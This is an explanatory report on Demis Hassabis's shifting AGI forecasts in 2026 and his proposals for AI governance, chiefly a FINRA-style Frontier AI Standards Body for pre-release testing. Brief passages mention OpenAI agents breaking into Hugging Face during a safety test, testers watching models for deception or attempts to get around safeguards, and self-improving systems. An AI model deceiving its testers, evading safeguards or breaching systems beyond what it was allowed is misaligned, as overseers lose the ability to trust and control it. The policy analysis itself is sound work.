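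The October forecast is different because its range, 2028 to 2029, falls entirely before 2030. Its midpoint and latest date are both between one and two years earlier than in his Stanford forecast. It is also among the most weakly documented of his recent forecasts. Kanchwala's report paraphrases the range and quotes only "It's soon" and "I'm updating nearer and nearer". Those quotes do show that he was bringing his date forward, whatever the exact range.

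Hassabis's forecast has not shortened as steadily as press accounts suggest. In January 2025 he said three to five years, but early in 2026 he gave five to ten years at Davos and five to eight in Delhi. 程 says the forecast shortened from five to ten years to three to five early in 2026, and then to two to three. Parekh, in *AI: Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps up on AGI*, wrote that the May 2026 forecast was earlier than any Hassabis had given before, which the January 2025 statement contradicts.

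澎湃新闻 reports that Hassabis gave "three to five years" at Stanford. According to McDowell's transcript, he did not use those words, but the conversion is fair because three to five years from May 2026 is 2029 to 2031. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) correctly describes his timetable as clearly tighter, though the headline uses only the near end of the range.

Some of the apparent shortening is just the passing of time. The December and October forecasts are ten months apart, so someone who always predicted 2030 would have gone from saying "five years" to saying "four". Hassabis went from "five to ten" to "two to three", which made the earliest date in his range about two years earlier and the latest about six years earlier.

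### The "foothills of the singularity"

Hassabis closed Google I/O on 19 May 2026 by referring to the "foothills" of the singularity. The phrase drew more attention than any other he used that year, though it gave no date for AGI. He told Semafor that his team had "debated it back and forth" beforehand. The singularity usually means a hypothetical point at which AI improves itself faster than people can understand or control. Hassabis uses the word for something milder, the era that AGI will bring. He explained at Stanford that "foothills" meant there was still a lot of work to do.

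Four months earlier, he had called Elon Musk's talk of a singularity "very premature", according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg interview. The two remarks are compatible if Musk meant that the singularity had arrived and Hassabis meant that it was approaching, but Hassabis was now using a word he had recently discouraged.

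He said he changed his forecast because AI agents had become useful in people's work during 2026 and several developments he had expected later were coming together. Axios reported that he was also more confident that the industry had found the right technical path.

### The missing abilities in late 2026

AI made major progress in mathematics after Hassabis drew up his list. In November 2026, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results.

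These results do not meet his standard for creativity, because people had already posed the problems. He made this distinction between solving and inventing at Davos in January, before the results arrived. He also predicted there that mathematics and coding would be easier to automate than natural science, because answers are easier to check. The distinction is becoming harder to maintain, though. When OpenAI published an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major problem in theoretical computer science, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz said the AI had invented a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026).

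His complaint about consistency has held up better. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of each question. Most of the errors were in visual perception.

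The evidence on longer tasks is mixed. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That is fast improvement, but Hassabis seems to have much more than a few hours in mind when he talks about long-term planning. None of these results tests continual learning.

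Google DeepMind has given mixed accounts of whether AI is speeding up its research. In October 2026 the company found no significant acceleration in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had taken over the laboratory from Hassabis, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, as The News International reported. Hassabis had brought his date forward in October, the same month the company reported no significant acceleration, so he may have been responding to progress elsewhere in the industry.

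澎湃新闻 suggests that Hassabis also based his October forecast on the progress of Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company he leads, which raised $2.1 billion in May 2026. The report does not quote him making this link. Isomorphic's progress would be weak evidence anyway, because AlphaFold and its successors are specialised systems, and success in designing drugs does not show that a system can do everything a person can.

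### Amodei and the sceptics

At Davos, Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought that AI might be better than people at everything in one to two years, "maybe a little longer". A year earlier, according to Kanchwala, he had forecast that AI would be better than almost all people at almost all tasks within two to three years. Both forecasts would mean 2027 or 2028, and Hassabis's forecast has since moved closer to those dates.

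They disagreed mainly about how quickly AI can take over the work of building AI. Amodei expected models that were good at coding and research to speed up the development of their successors. He said some Anthropic engineers already let the model write all their code, and that models might do most or all of a software engineer's job within six to twelve months. Hassabis agreed that this could work in coding and mathematics, but doubted that it would work as quickly in natural science, where checking an answer may require an experiment, or in robotics, where hardware limits the pace. Amodei said he would prefer Hassabis's longer timeline because it would leave more time to deal with the risks.

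Others think both forecasts are far too early. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, thinks AGI is decades away, according to Fast Company Middle East. The computer scientist Wendy Hall rejected both the framing and the timeline when she shared the stage with Hassabis at the WCIT interview. Neither account gives their reasons, so it is hard to say exactly where they disagree with him. One reason for doubt is that continual learning and long-term planning, both on his own list, are old research problems. He still expected to need one or two major breakthroughs, according to the summary of the same interview, and nobody can predict when those will come.

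### Can anyone check his forecasts?

Hassabis's one-line definition of AGI has stayed much the same, and it makes an early claim of success difficult. He is therefore less open than most to the objection that AGI is too vague to forecast, and that a company can redefine it to claim success or excuse delay.

In January 2025 Hassabis listed reasoning among the abilities AI systems still lacked, but in February 2026 he did not. One would expect this change if his definition of AGI stayed fixed while the systems improved. A drawback of requiring every human ability is that he can always point to one that is still missing.

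He also has a commercial interest in the subject. Short timelines help AI companies attract money and staff, and he delivered his most famous line about AGI at the end of a product launch. At Stanford he raised the same concern about some of his peers, saying that they were "way too certain" and might have ulterior motives, such as raising money. He gave later dates than Brin in 2025 and Amodei in January 2026, which suggests that his forecasts were not purely promotional. This evidence is weaker now, because his October forecast brought him much closer to Amodei.

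A more serious problem is that Hassabis has not published a method for turning evidence about computing power, research progress or missing abilities into a date. He switches between ranges, odds and phrases such as "a few short years", so it is often unclear whether he has changed his mind or only his wording. He has long stuck to 2030, which shows that he did not make the date up to suit the current boom, but he may still be anchored to a guess from 2010.

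His forecasts so far have been difficult to prove wrong. In May 2023 he said AGI could be "just a few years" away, but added "maybe within a decade". More than three years later, AGI by his definition has not arrived, but the longer estimate runs until 2033. The October range is much easier to test, because it will be wrong if no system meets his standard by the end of 2029.

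## What national and international bodies does Hassabis want to govern AGI?

Since 2023 Hassabis has argued for international bodies to govern AGI, modelled on existing ones for climate science, particle physics and nuclear energy. In July 2026 he proposed an American testing organisation that could start work within months.

### The climate panel, CERN and the IAEA

In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, Hassabis told The Guardian that he wanted governments to begin with an equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. After that he hoped for an equivalent of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, to research AI safety. He said there might one day also be an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, to audit AI systems. He accepted that none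 of these comparisons fitted AI exactly.

By February 2025 Hassabis was proposing a larger role for the CERN-like project. Countries would use it to work together on the last steps of research towards AGI, as safely as possible. The IAEA-like body would watch for dangerous projects elsewhere. He also wanted something like a technically expert United Nations above both, through which many countries would decide how to use the technology.

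The climate panel (IPCC) is the easiest of these bodies to copy, and governments have partly done so. The Bletchley summit led to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by experts from many countries under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. But the IPCC takes five to seven years to complete each full assessment of published research, while AI models change within months and companies keep much of the evidence about them unpublished. A panel also cannot make anyone act on its findings, as the response to climate change has shown.

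CERN works because its member states share the cost of machines that none of them would build alone, and because it has had no commercial competitors. Companies developing AGI already own the computers, employ the researchers and expect enormous profits. A joint project would slow the race to build AGI only if these companies handed over the final steps of development to it, and Hassabis's short descriptions of the idea do not explain what would make them do that. CERN also publishes its results, whereas Hassabis worries that bad actors could misuse published AI.

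The IAEA's inspectors keep track of uranium and plutonium, which are scarce and hard to make. A trained AI model would be harder to track because it is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy. Inspectors could watch the large data centres where companies train new models, but that would not help with models already in circulation. There would also be a political difficulty, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the five nuclear powers it recognises from the inspections it requires of its other members. An AI agency on the same terms would have less authority over the United States and China than over other countries, although inspection would matter most in those two.

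### Paris, and a pause with a condition

In June 2025, four months after the Paris summit, Hassabis said at the SXSW festival in London that geopolitics made an agreement between countries on AI rules look hard to reach, but he hoped they would see the need for one as AI became more capable. He seems to still want an agreement but to have lost confidence that governments will reach one soon.

At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause in AI development if every other company and country joined. He said he thought he would. His answer fits the reason he gave for not signing the 2023 pause letter.

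Hassabis's answer committed him to very little, since nobody was offering such an agreement. It also depended on the monitoring body he had proposed earlier, because no laboratory could be sure its rivals had stopped without inspections. No government had created a body to carry them out.

### The Frontier AI Standards Body

In July 2026 Hassabis turned to what one country could do first. According to Axios, he had spent months briefing the Trump administration, other laboratory leaders and European officials. He said the other laboratory leaders agreed with him "at a high level". In June, the administration had used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. Anthropic then negotiated for two and a half weeks to release them, with no established procedure. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call".

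Hassabis's model for a Standards Body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. The firms fund FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. In his essay, Hassabis proposed that AI companies should likewise provide most of the Standards Body's money, under federal oversight. The body would need a lot of money to hire leading researchers and pay for the computing power that large-scale tests require. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. He told Axios that independent members should hold a majority, and he had in mind people such as winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

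If an American company trains a model that scores above certain thresholds on benchmarks the Standards Body has chosen, the model counts as "Frontier-class" and the company becomes a "Frontier Lab". Hassabis does not say who would run these benchmarks. A company that tested its own model might be tempted to keep the score down, though he expects companies to want the label for its prestige.

The Standards Body would encourage Heron's maker to follow good practice, such as publishing a model card, vetting key staff and funding enough safety research. Google would have fallen short in 2025, when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card.

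The company would share Heron for testing up to 30 days before release. The testers would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, with help from federal agencies and the US National Labs where national security was involved. They could also run Heron as an agent and watch for deception or attempts to get around its safeguards. Other tests would check whether it watermarks the images it makes and writes out its reasoning in a form people can read.

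Suppose the testers find that Heron can help a beginner make a dangerous pathogen. In the first stage of the plan, testing is voluntary. The company could fix the fault, delay the release or release Heron anyway, and Hassabis mentions no penalty for doing so. The second stage would begin once the tests had proved "effective and robust". Heron would then have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market. If a critical flaw were found after release, the company would work with the Standards Body to deal with it.

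Heron's successor would face different tests, because the Standards Body would update them, perhaps every quarter, and replace those that had become outdated or too easy. It would consult AI companies at first, but Hassabis wants it to learn to write its own tests and keep them secret from those companies. A company that knows the questions can tune a model to answer them, and a good score is then weak evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere.

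The Standards Body could also coordinate a slowdown among the Frontier Labs if the situation became serious enough. Models below the thresholds, for example from start-ups or universities, would be exempt from the process.

That exemption could become a problem because Hassabis wants the Standards Body to update the thresholds as AI improves. If it only raised them, a model as capable as Heron might be exempt two years later, even though it would be just as useful to someone making a pathogen and perhaps free to download. This risk is similar to the one Hassabis warns about with open models. The Standards Body could avoid it by tying some thresholds to dangerous abilities, however capable the best models are by then. His essay allows but does not require this.

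### Would the companies control it?

LeCun's 2023 charge of regulatory capture applies more strongly to an organisation that the companies would fund and whose first tests they would help write. Large laboratories could also afford procedures that a new rival could not, although the exemption protects newcomers until their models reach the frontier.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published nine days after the essay, argued that design choices would decide whether a FINRA-style body worked. Hassabis had already made some of those choices by proposing federal oversight, a mostly independent board, secret tests and outside auditors, all of which would make regulatory capture harder.

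He leaves out other choices that matter as much, such as who would appoint the board and whether a laboratory could threaten to withhold its money after a bad result. He also sets no limits on staff moving between the Standards Body and the companies it tests. A Turing Award does not make somebody independent, either. LeCun was working for Facebook when he received his, and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the prize, was working for Google.

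### The voluntary stage, and Amodei's alternative

A voluntary test does little about the prisoners' dilemma that Hassabis describes, because a laboratory that skips the test can still release first. His wording also sets no minimum notice period. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reported that laboratories should share models 30 days before launch, but Hassabis wrote "up to 30 days", so a company could comply by sharing its model two days before release.

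Hassabis replies that compulsory testing "could quickly follow". Waiting is reasonable, since a law that made companies pass an unreliable test might block safe models and approve dangerous ones. But he gives no deadline, does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough, and does not mention the need for a law. FINRA is a poor guide here because it gets its authority from federal law, which requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join.

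Both stages also begin late, because a laboratory can use a model internally for months before release, including to help build the next one. Hassabis expects such recursive self-improvement to bring new risks. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 did so during a safety test, when a check before release would not yet have covered them. Hassabis includes strong internal cybersecurity in his list of good practices, but the Standards Body would only encourage these practices.

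Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called for binding regulation through a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with the power to block unsafe models, according to Axios. The FAA certifies each new type of aircraft before airlines can fly it. The second stage of Hassabis's plan is closer to this than to FINRA, which mainly licenses and disciplines brokers. Both men therefore think someone should eventually be able to stop a release, but they disagree about whether the government itself should hold that power.

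An agency like the FAA would rely less on company funding and would have clear legal authority from the start. It would probably take longer to create and might struggle to match AI labs' salaries. A public agency could also be captured by the industry it regulates. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes later crashed, killing 346 people.

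### Why would China accept an American standard?

Hassabis wrote that his framework could apply to frontier models from any country, whether open or closed. Foreign companies would have to pass its tests to enter the American market. That would give a company that wants American customers a reason to cooperate, but a developer that posts its model online for free would have much less reason to. Hassabis does not explain how the United States would stop people from downloading such a model.

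Chinese laboratories would have another reason to refuse, because some of the National Labs that would help test models also design American nuclear weapons. Few Chinese companies would want to show those labs an unreleased model.

Hassabis hopes the standard will spread to other countries but says little about how. He writes that the American effort would be a "strong starting point" and would "ideally" lead other countries to agree on how to manage the worst risks. He does not mention China in the essay. American allies may be easier to persuade than China. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about DeepMind, argues in Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026) that Europe will have to follow the American lead.

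China matters most for the slowdown, because Chinese laboratories could catch up if they stayed outside it while the others waited. In January Hassabis said he would support a pause only if every country joined, but in July he proposed that an American body could coordinate a slowdown among Frontier Labs. Semafor compared his proposal with "Plan A", a blueprint by AI researchers who want countries to delay superintelligence together. Plan A starts with the international agreement that Hassabis leaves until later.

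Even within the United States, competitors who agree to hold back their products in a slowdown risk breaking antitrust law. Courts have given the securities industry some protection from antitrust law because a federal agency supervises it, so the slowdown power might not work without federal oversight.

### From the essay to a plan without the government

Hassabis told Axios he wanted the Standards Body working "before year-end". Within a week of the essay, the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator to vet AI models with help from industry, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Officials then circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, but the order stalled, as The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported.

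Accounts of the reason differ slightly, though both could be true. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, wrote that the order lacked support inside the administration. 李 (2026), in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, pointed to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. 李 added that the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

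In September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, an idea that came from Hassabis's proposal, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They provisionally called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

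This body is weaker than the one in the essay. It would set standards for pre-release testing and incident reporting, and would certify outside auditors. But 李 reported that the working group had not decided whether the body should run tests itself, since a government centre already does some of that work. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to take part in the first round. Stan noted that the body's enforcement powers were also unsettled.

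Without federal supervision, Hassabis's plan would lose its main safeguard against capture, and the companies might lose their legal cover for a slowdown. Bill Gates said the same month that self-regulation was not enough for AI. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier industry group, told reporters that companies and policymakers sometimes create new organisations mainly to respond to public concern.

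In late September the launch was still months away, and by early December there was no sign that the new authority had begun work. Hassabis could still get an organisation by his deadline, but probably not the federally overseen one he asked for.

### Dublin and the British plan

At the Dublin summit on 14 October, Hassabis called for an international body to set standards for developing and using AI safely, according to Aristegui Noticias' *Google DeepMind pide estándares internacionales para el desarrollo y uso seguro* (2026). He wanted certification to be proportionate to the risks and to change quickly with the technology, so that regulation did not hold back innovation. This is much like the July plan on a larger scale.

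Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was more direct about legislation at the same event. The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026) reported that he called for new laws and told his industry to get over its allergy to regulation.

The American plan is therefore best understood as a first step towards an international monitor like the IAEA. Hassabis called it a starting point in July and was asking for the international version three months later. The plan does not lead towards his CERN for AGI in the same way, because rival companies would go on building AGI separately and a common body would test the results. He mentions neither CERN nor the IAEA in the essay. He may still prefer a joint project, but it is not part of this plan.

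Some governments were moving in a similar direction. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for compulsory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Hassabis would leave compulsory testing until later.

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that humans must always keep control of AI and warned that systems might soon improve themselves without human direction. He had spoken to Hassabis and Amodei two days earlier, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Burnham wants countries to agree that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers should report risks and incidents quickly, that independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and that AI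 should be kept out of the hands of bad actors. He hopes to put these principles into a "Manchester Compact" when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. China belongs to the G20, so it would have a part in writing the rules, which it would not under the July plan.

Hassabis shared Burnham's statement online. He wrote that human oversight and adaptable safety standards were essential as AI development sped up, and that he looked forward to working with governments on the right balance between potential and risk, according to 凤凰网's *伯纳姆警告AI或逼近自我进化临界点，划红线称人类必须掌控AI* (2026). He supported the general aim but did not commit to compulsory tests or to any particular power for an international body. Britain's AI Security Institute, which Hassabis endorsed in 2023 when it was called the AI Safety Institute, is to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20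 meeting, in Miami.
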